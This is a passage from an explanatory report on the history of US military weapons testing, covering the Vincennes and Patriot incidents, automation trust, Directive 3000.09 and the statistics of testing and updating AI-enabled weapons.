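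In 1986 Congress made such live-fire tests compulsory. Before a major system that protects its crew can go beyond early production, the Pentagon has to test a combat-equipped version by firing at it the weapons the system is likely to face. The defense secretary can waive a test of the complete system if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but has to tell Congress how the Pentagon will assess the system instead. DOT&E later took over supervising the tests. They show what happens when an enemy hits a vehicle, which an ordinary operational test with simulated fire cannot.

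### The Gulf War as a test

The Air Force used JSTARS in the 1991 Gulf War while the system was still in development. Its radar had first flown in a full test only in December 1988. The two development aircraft sent to the Gulf flew 49 combat sorties. When Iraqi troops attacked the Saudi town of Khafji, JSTARS crews spotted about 80 vehicles on the way to join them, and American aircraft stopped the column.

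Congress wanted to speed up JSTARS production after the war. The Air Force resisted, arguing that combat had shown which parts of the system needed more work and had not removed the need for operational testing. Later results supported its caution. Testers evaluated JSTARS again during the NATO mission in Bosnia in early 1996. According to the usual account, crews achieved a "mission effectiveness" rate of 98%. DOT&E found that, in the same operation, the aircraft broke down too often, missed its reliability requirement and spent too little time on station. With a heavy fuel load, it also needed about 11,000 feet of runway, while the NATO standard was 8,000. The Pentagon approved full production that September.

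Both assessments of JSTARS could be right. Commanders had nothing else like it, so even an aircraft that broke down often was very useful. But a fleet that has to watch a front day and night needs reliable aircraft, and a few successful weeks over a desert could not show whether JSTARS was reliable enough.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117 and laser-guided bombs had a reputation for near-perfect accuracy. GAO's 1997 study *Operation Desert Storm: Evaluation of the Air Campaign* compared manufacturers' and Pentagon claims with strike records. The Air Force and Lockheed had reported that 80% of the F-117's bombs hit their targets, but GAO put the rate between 41 and 60%. GAO found that about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other records. Its estimate also accounted for bombs that crews never released, often because of bad weather.

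One manufacturer had advertised "one target, one bomb". GAO calculated that aircraft had used an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target judged destroyed. Some of that was unnecessary, because commanders often sent another strike without knowing that an earlier one had succeeded.

GAO still considered the F-117 highly effective, and even 41% was far better than unguided bombing could achieve against a single building. The error in the 80% figure mattered more for planning because, as with Anderson's missiles, halving the success rate can triple the number of weapons needed for each target.

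### Which fast programmes worked

Neither proven parts nor freedom from bureaucracy can explain why the F-117 worked and the Sergeant York did not, because both programmes had these advantages. The F-117, for example, borrowed its engines from the F/A-18 and much of its flight control system from the F-16. Small groups ran both programmes with little outside scrutiny, and both weapons went into production before operational testing was complete.

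A better explanation is what each programme had tested before it committed itself. The greatest uncertainty about the F-117 was whether radar would detect it, and the Have Blue test flights had resolved that. For the Sergeant York, it was whether old parts would work together against real aircraft, which a short test of immature prototypes could not show. When problems arose, Perry, who met his F-117 team every two months, could change the plan, while the Army's contract gave it a financial reason to keep buying the Sergeant York on schedule.

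The two weapons also had different jobs. An F-117 pilot usually flew a planned route at night to a fixed target. A Sergeant York crew had to find a helicopter near the ground and hit it before it fired or disappeared. The Gulf War began almost ten years after the first F-117 was delivered, so the aircraft's success over Baghdad is weak evidence of how it would have performed in 1983.

The other weapons in GAO's 1985 review fit the pattern less closely. Starting production early made failure more expensive but did not guarantee it. American aircraft relied heavily on HARM against Iraqi radars in 1991, although the missile had entered production with too little testing. The B-1B, which GAO had criticised for the same reason, was not used in the war.

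With so few cases, it is easy to find an explanation that fits. Suppose two fast programmes succeeded, two failed, and two of the four had tested their riskiest idea first. Even if that testing made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that those two were also the successes. A historian can also compare dozens of other features, such as the contract or the manager's personality, and some will match the results by luck. The case for testing the riskiest part first therefore rests more on what happened within each programme than on how many succeeded. Perry had the results from Have Blue before he ordered a fleet, while the Army had already ordered 146 Sergeant Yorks by the time it learned whether they worked.

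## 1988 to 2003: automated air defence in combat

The Sergeant York never reached combat, but two larger American air-defence systems did. Aegis, the Navy's shipboard system, combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft and missiles and assign weapons to them. Patriot is a mobile Army system of radars, control stations and missile launchers. A crew may have only a minute or two to respond to an incoming missile, so engineers designed both systems to carry out most of an engagement automatically. Their use between 1988 and 2003 is the earliest substantial combat record of machines classifying and engaging targets.

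### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft used the same airfield, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters there about a week earlier. The Vincennes's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14. Seven minutes after take-off, the ship hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

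Aegis had recorded the radar data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare it with what the crew remembered. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes the differences.

| | Aegis data at launch | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
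| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | One that any aircraft could use | One linked to Iranian F-14s |

Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to work it out. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to coded radio queries, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). One operator saw a reply with the F-14 code. It probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had aimed his query at the airfield as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. He announced an F-14, and most of the crew accepted it. One officer said it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

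The mistake about altitude came later, and nobody has fully explained it. Rogers received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. An operator then began wrongly reporting that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously make the evidence fit. The investigators also thought the operator might have mistaken the falling range for the altitude.

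*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) discusses a third possibility, that the crew read another aircraft's data. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed the number to 4131 to match another ship's label. The number 4474 was soon reassigned to a US Navy aircraft more than 100 miles away that was descending to land on a carrier. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have seen a descending aircraft. The inquiry concluded that the data link had not mixed up the tracks, but its timeline shows that an operator briefly selected track 4474. The aircraft on that track was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner.

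The displays made such mistakes more likely. The large screens Rogers and his advisers watched could not show live altitude. Smaller readouts gave it as a number, so an operator had to remember earlier readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, but the display did not have one. The controls were awkward too. One operator pressed a button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system accepted it, because a colleague had not finished authorising the shot.

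The inquiry found that Aegis had performed excellently, that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and that Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly towards a battle. It added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed in his endorsement that the system had worked as designed, but also recommended redesigning the displays. Both statements make sense if "system" means only the radar and computers. However, the system failed by the standard of operational testing, which is supposed to cover the crew as well.

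The Navy's Aegis tests had given little warning. Three weeks after the shooting, GAO published a review of the tests, researched beforehand. According to Ding, it found that crews could predict roughly when a test attack would come, from which direction and of what type. They could therefore practise shooting down attackers, but not deciding whether an approaching aircraft was an attacker.

Rogers also had reason to fear waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy then reminded captains that they could fire before being shot at. But the captain of USS Sides, a less advanced ship about 18 miles from the Vincennes, watched the same airliner and judged it no threat because it was on course to pass his ship and he had detected no radar signals from it.

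### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced this failure to a rounding error.

When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The computer then examines only that area, called the range gate. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and continues tracking.

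The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software then converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could store only 24 bits. GAO's figures imply that each tick lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, so the total error was:

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

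A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances assume a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres a second. At 3,750 miles an hour, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the gate would shift by about 575 metres after 100 hours. Patriot lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by about 137 metres, so the shift was far too large at either speed. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its computer was searching the wrong part of the sky.

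The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time, so after 20 hours it would reach 50%, at which point Patriot could not track a Scud. Army officials did not calculate this limit. They assumed that other crews were not running their batteries for eight hours at a time.

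The Army corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it told Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause a problem, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and taken 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging transport in a war zone took time.

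Engineers had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. To avoid detection, a battery was meant to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. After four hours, the clock error would have shifted the gate by about 9 metres for a target at that speed, which was too little to matter. In Saudi Arabia the Army kept batteries in fixed positions for days and used them against missiles at least two and a half times as fast, so the error grew large enough to be fatal.

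The Army could also have found the fault easily by running a battery for a day and then testing it against a simulated Scud, and it did run an endurance test after the war. It took only five days to produce a correction, one of six software changes it made during the conflict. A clear order to restart the computer every few hours would have protected the barracks without new software.

### How many Scuds Patriot stopped

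Patriot had seemed almost perfect until Dhahran. On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The Army later claimed success rates of about 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then lowered them to 70% and 40% in April 1992. That September, GAO reported that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest evidence that a warhead was destroyed.

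The fall was partly due to a change in what people counted. An Army general told Congress that "intercept" meant only that the paths of a Patriot and a Scud had crossed. A Patriot could explode near a Scud and still leave the warhead to hit the ground. Iraq's Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, which made the warhead hard to pick out among the pieces.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage of the engagements and argued that Patriot had destroyed very few warheads, possibly none. His critics replied that ordinary video was too slow to show whether a warhead had been destroyed, because a Scud could travel more than 60 metres between frames.

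Better data might have settled the argument, but Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to use portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, according to GAO. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the Army learned of the clock problem. The evidence for most engagements could not show whether the warhead had survived, so the 9% is not an estimate of Patriot's success rate. But the figure gave the Army little reason to trust Patriot as much as it soon did.

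### Learning to trust the automatic mode

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how that trust developed. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person has to authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot worked much lower, where friendly aircraft also flew and mistakes were more likely. Early studies found that the automatic mode could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations involving aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

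Ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to control every step, so crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. The Army was confident in the mode after the war, despite anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about over-reliance on automation, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army instead reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

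Hawley argues that automation often increases the skill an operator needs, because the operator has to understand the machine well enough to notice when it is wrong, after hours in which it has been right. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is at the controls. AI-assisted targeting in 2026 raises the same concern.

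The Vincennes crew had made the opposite mistake by believing each other over their computer, which had the right altitude. Telling operators to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have prevented one kind of accident and encouraged the other. Operators need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, which they can learn only from tests and training that include its failures.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

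During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, though batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Iraqi missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight.

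Two of the Patriot units' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait classified the British Tornado described in the first section as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a faulty IFF transponder on the Tornado and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed what he took for an enemy battery, though nobody was hurt.

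After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a chance to check targets before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, a precaution that depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in. About a week later, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, Hawley writes, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's radar seeker found no ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the missile killed the pilot.

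The Defense Science Board found three broad problems. The IFF equipment worked very badly. Patriot batteries received too little information from other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. As at Dhahran, the Army was using Patriot in conditions it was not designed for.

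Some of these faults were already known. The IFF equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board said it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. According to an account that Ding quotes, operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Meanwhile, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Pentagon had spent $3 billion since 1991 on improving Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. The Scuds that got through in 1991 had shown the harm that a failure to function could do, while the risk of wrongful action had produced only test findings and near misses before 2003.

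### Why testing did not reveal the danger

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500. By the formula for tests without a failure, testers would need about 47,000 friendly sorties without a shootdown to show with 90% confidence that the rate was lower than that, which is more than the coalition flew in the whole war. A test with 100 friendly flights would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of producing a shootdown.

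These figures treat every sortie as equally risky, but many aircraft never flew near a Patriot, and others passed several batteries. The F/A-18 shooting also required an unusual combination of circumstances, in which several Patriot radars operating close together followed the same aircraft and produced a false track. A test with a single battery could not have reproduced the false track, however many aircraft flew past.

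Testers could have learned more by measuring each step that leads to a shooting, as Ault did for the Sparrow missile. Suppose Patriot misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 100, IFF fails to correct the error one time in ten, and the crew fails to stop the shot one time in 20. Multiplying these rates gives one friendly aircraft shot down in every 20,000. No affordable test could measure that rate directly, but a few hundred trials of each step would give a useful estimate.

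If the crew over-trusts the system and accepts every classification, the last safeguard disappears and the invented rate rises to one in 1,000. Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps fail independently, which is unlikely if the crew has been trained to trust the computer. Exercises and operational tests before 2003 had revealed problems with the first two steps. The tests were too small to show how often Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft, but they had given the Army enough information to start fixing the causes.

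### Real threats and shared blame

None of this shows that the Navy and Army should have done without automation. Hawley, one of Patriot's strongest critics, says that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large ballistic missile attack, because people checking every step could not keep up. In such an attack, a crew that trusts the system too little could let missiles through.

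Restrictions on Patriot had a similar drawback. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, a rule meant to prevent wrongful action could have caused a deadly failure to function.

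Commanders could have chosen a less drastic rule that barred Patriot from engaging aircraft but still let it engage ballistic missiles. Philip Coyle, a former director of DOT&E, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. A ban on engaging aircraft might have saved the Tornado, but only if it also covered objects that Patriot had classified as anti-radiation missiles. It would not have saved the F/A-18, which was shot down because of a false ballistic missile track.

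Crews and commanders shared the blame in both systems. On the Vincennes, an experienced officer passed on the report of a descending aircraft without checking the readout in front of him. The regional command had told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", an instruction it later corrected. The Patriot crews were inexperienced, but they had mostly done what the Army taught them. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who ordered the launchers to ready, arguing that he could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board knew things the officer could not have known at the time.

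Blaming the crews also doesn't explain why the Army trained them so little for such a difficult job. After 2003 the Army added checks before a launch and taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but it did not make the training much longer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents were still happening in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

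## 2012 to 2026: the Third Offset and the testing of AI-enabled autonomy

While Army testers were still finding faults in Patriot's automated classifications, the Pentagon was planning to rely much more on machines. Robert Work became deputy defense secretary in May 2014. The next month he and his aides Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari drew up the program that became the Third Offset.

### What the Third Offset proposed and paid for

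Gentile and colleagues describe five lines of effort in the plan. The Pentagon would treat China and Russia as competitors, develop new ways of fighting, look for new technology, and use wargames to judge which ideas were useful. The Pentagon would also decide which capabilities to reveal to deter an opponent and which to hide. None of the five dealt with how to test the resulting weapons, but a Defense Science Board study that strongly influenced Work recommended new ways to test software that learns.

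Work thought AI would help American forces understand a battle and act on it faster than their opponents. According to ExecutiveGov, he named five areas for experiments: learning machines, computers that help people decide, tools that assist people in combat, teams of people and machines, and semi-autonomous weapons. Hagel named no particular technology when he announced the programme, but he expected new inventions, combined with new ways of using them, to restore the American lead.

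The programme was small. The Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for fiscal year 2017 and $18 billion over five years, Inside Defense reported, with more than $6 billion of the five-year total for classified work. The budget analyst Katherine Blakeley estimated in Federal News Network that the core areas alone, such as learning systems and human-machine teams, would receive about $1 billion of a defence budget of nearly $600 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) reports that the Pentagon's total research request for fiscal year 2017 rose by less than 1% after inflation.

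The armed services also resisted, because they feared that new technology would lead to cuts in ships, brigades and squadrons. Robert Work therefore looked for small successes. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, turned the Navy's SM-6 air-defence missile into one that could also hit ships. The Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) offered technology companies contracts within about 60 days. It used a $1.5 million contract to buy Navy special forces small drones that could blow open a door and map the room behind it. Raj Shah, who ran DIUx, thought the new way of buying mattered more than any of the products.

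| Third Offset effort | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel | Senior officials coordinated the programme | Last met in mid-2018 |
| DIUx | Fast contracts with technology companies | Became the permanent Defense Innovation Unit in 2018 |
| Strategic Capabilities Office | New uses for existing weapons | Survived a 2019 attempt to move it under DARPA |
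| Joint space operations centre | Sharing information between the military and intelligence agencies | Became the National Space Defense Center in 2017 |
| Project Maven | AI to search drone video | Still in use in 2026 |

Robert Work started Project Maven in April 2017. Drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven used machine learning to search it for useful intelligence. Google helped until its employees protested against working on what they called "the business of war", and its reluctance to continue showed that the Pentagon had little leverage over the firms whose technology it wanted.

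Work left the Pentagon in July 2017, and his successor, Patrick Shanahan, had less interest in the programme. Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, dropped the name but kept many of the ideas. His 2018 National Defense Strategy made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main concern and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Gentile and colleagues consider this a success, although they found no set of weapons from the programme that offset Chinese or Russian strengths. The Third Offset fielded too few weapons to show much about how the Pentagon tests AI under pressure. It mattered more for persuading officials that they needed such weapons soon.

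### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon already had rules for these weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its original text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2012), aimed to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are the most serious kind of wrongful action, the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target.

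The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise weapons developers, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits. Neither version bans autonomous weapons. The new directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and identify potential targets and suggest which to attack first.

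Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

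The testing rules are broader than the review because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons. They apply even if a programme uses a faster route such as the middle tier of acquisition, which Congress created in 2015 for prototyping or fielding within about five years. Developers must carry out realistic developmental and operational tests and look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational test, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Each service must also monitor its weapons for changes in design or operating environment that require more testing.

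The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but gives no reliability figure or confidence level, leaving the Pentagon's head of research to set minimum thresholds. The AGREE report had shown in 1957 how to write such numbers into a contract, although choosing an acceptable rate of wrongful attacks is much harder than choosing how long a radar should run. The directive acknowledges that the two kinds of failure compete, stating that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

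Some exemptions from the senior review apply to risky uses. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. It probably includes Patriot and Aegis in missile defense, and Patriot's worst mistakes in 2003 came from classifying friendly aircraft as missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. If a poorly trained crew approves every target the software suggests, as Hawley feared, the weapon is autonomous in practice but still exempt from the review.

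The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Testing is still required, but the weapon can then be fielded without senior reviewers checking the results. Outsiders cannot tell how well the process works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

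On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the reviews should ensure autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, so the rules described here are from the 2023 version. A Senate committee also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but its approval did not make them law.

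Much of the debate is about definitions. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its definition of an autonomous weapon includes one that can attack without an operator's approval. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain of software that finds, chooses and attacks a target as a weapon system, while Just Security thinks tighter definitions would be enough. CSIS has the better argument on testing, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. That probably excludes a program like Maven, even though an error in such a program can send a reliable missile to the wrong building.

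### Why learned software is harder to test

Programmers teach software to recognise a tank by showing it many labelled pictures, rather than by writing down what a tank looks like. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers in the software until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody can read those numbers as a set of rules, so testers have to rely heavily on how the software behaves in tests.

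Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible situations. Suppose ten conditions, such as light, weather and viewing angle, affect whether a drone recognises a vehicle, and each has five settings. That makes 5^10, or almost 9.8 million, combinations. A thousand flights would cover about one in 10,000 of them.

If testers could draw situations at random in the same proportions as in a war, 230 trials without a failure would support 99% reliability at 90% confidence, however many combinations there were. But the 99% would be an average, and it could hide a rare situation in which the software nearly always fails. With hardware, engineers can often infer performance between tested conditions. If a rocket motor works at −10°C and at 30°C, it will probably work at 15°C. A learned recogniser, however, may identify a truck from two angles and miss it from one in between.

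Testers also do not know the right proportions of test conditions in advance. Suppose software is right 99% of the time in desert and 80% of the time in snow. If 95% of the tests take place in desert and the rest in snow, its measured error rate is just under 2%. In a war fought half in desert and half in snow, the same software would have an error rate of 10.5%, more than five times as high. The Army ran into a similar problem with Patriot in 1991.

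An opponent makes this worse by looking for the situations the software handles badly. Suppose a pattern of paint causes an error nine times in ten but appears in only one test in 1,000. The pattern adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the measured error rate, but an opponent who discovers it can paint it on every vehicle.

Such weaknesses are sometimes easy to find. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, describes in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) how eight US Marines tried to approach a robot undetected. Its software had been trained to detect people on data from Marines walking around. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. In 2025 DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks military AI in more sophisticated ways. Such a team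 can prove that a weakness exists, but a more inventive enemy may still find one that the team missed.

### How an update resets the count

Suppose a drone's recognition software passes 230 live trials in a row, then classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle during an exercise. Engineers retrain the software with more pictures of tractors, and the new version identifies tractors correctly.

But retraining may also have changed how the software recognises ambulances, so strictly speaking, the count of successes restarts at zero. If the new version passes 20 live trials, that shows with 90% confidence only that it is at least 89% reliable.

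A new version can score higher overall and still make mistakes the old one did not. Suppose the old version got 990 of 1,000 recorded scenes right and the new one gets 993. The new version might have corrected eight of the ten old mistakes and made five new ones, any of which could be worse than the mistakes it corrected.

If the team can run ten live trials a week and every trial succeeds, the amount of evidence for each version of the software depends on how often the team updates it.

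| Weeks between updates | Live trials of each version | Reliability supported at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 89% |
| 4 | 40 | 94% |
| 13 | 130 | 98% |
| 23 | 230 | 99% |

If the team updates every few weeks, as Bajraktari thought modern war required, it can never show directly that any version is 99% reliable. Updating might still be right, because an old version with excellent test results is little use once the enemy has learned to fool it.

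The team can reuse some of the old evidence by running the new version on the sensor recordings from the first 230 trials and checking its answers, which takes minutes. This works well for a program that only labels pictures, but less well for one that steers, because a different decision early in the flight would have changed what the drone's sensors recorded later.

Engineers could also count each old trial as half a new one. The 230 old trials and 20 new ones would then equal 135 new trials, enough to support a reliability of about 98%. The discount depends on a judgement of how similar the two versions are, and a team with a deadline has an obvious reason to overestimate the similarity.

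Drones that run the same software share its faults. If 100 drones each have an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong object on a mission, there will be one such attack per mission on average, and ten or more on the same mission would be very rare. If they instead share a fault that appears in 1% of missions and affects every drone, the average is still one wrongful attack per mission, but all 100 drones attack the wrong object on about one mission in 100, and none do on the rest. A commander who had seen 50 missions without a wrongful attack might therefore be more confident than the evidence justifies.

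Shared software complicates testing for the same reason. Flying 100 identical drones past the same vehicle in the same light provides little more evidence than flying one.

### Simulation, staged release and monitoring

The Pentagon is still working out how to deal with these problems. The National Academies' 2023 report *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, under which testing continues after fielding and covers a system's users as well as its software.

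Simulation is the cheapest way to get more trials, including ones too dangerous to stage, and a computer can search for the conditions in which the software fails. Engineers then reproduce some of the simulated engagements with real equipment. If the real drone flies a different path or its camera produces noisier images than in the simulation, they correct the simulator and run the engagements again.

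Suppose the simulator predicts one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements, and 50 live trials produce none. At 90% confidence, the live trials rule out only rates above about 4.5%, which is 450 times the predicted rate. Confidence in the lower figure therefore depends on the simulator, and simulation is better at finding faults than at showing that none are left. Live trials can show whether the simulator models cameras and flight paths accurately, but nobody can check its model of enemy behavior until there is a war.

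Another method is to release new software in stages. A service might first let the software record what it would have done while people make the decisions. It could then install it on ten drones out of 200, in an area with no civilians, and extend it to the others if no problems appear. Three hundred flights without a wrongful action would put the rate of such actions below about 0.8% per flight, at 90% confidence, provided the flights were varied enough to count as separate trials. A staged release also limits the harm from a shared fault, because most of the fleet does not have the new version yet.

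Staged release works well for phone apps and cars, which people use every day. Most weapons rarely fire in peacetime, so the first stage could last for years without a realistic engagement. In wartime there are plenty of engagements, but also pressure to skip the stages.

Monitoring continues after the release. The drones record their sensor data and the software's decisions, and analysts look for mistakes or for surroundings unlike the training data. This could catch problems such as the move from desert to snow before they caused much harm, but it may be slow to catch a rare error. If the software makes one wrongful attack in 1,000 engagements and the fleet has 50 engagements a week, the first will come after about 20 weeks on average, and analysts will still have to recognise it as a mistake. Combat records may be too poor for that, as GAO found with the F-117.

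### Safety cases

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a written argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this drone will not attack outside its assigned area", divides it into smaller claims that tests or analysis can support, and lists the argument's assumptions. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for building safety cases for machine learning, covering development from the choice of training data to the finished system.

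A good safety case makes it easier to see what an update has affected. If engineers retrain the target recogniser, they have to renew the evidence for every claim that depends on it, but perhaps not the evidence about the brakes or the radio. A good safety case also gives critics specific claims to challenge.

But people can write a persuasive argument for an unsafe system. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009 and found that it had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A safety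 case for a weapon that officials have already promised to field could easily have the same flaws.

### Run-time assurance and Auto GCAS

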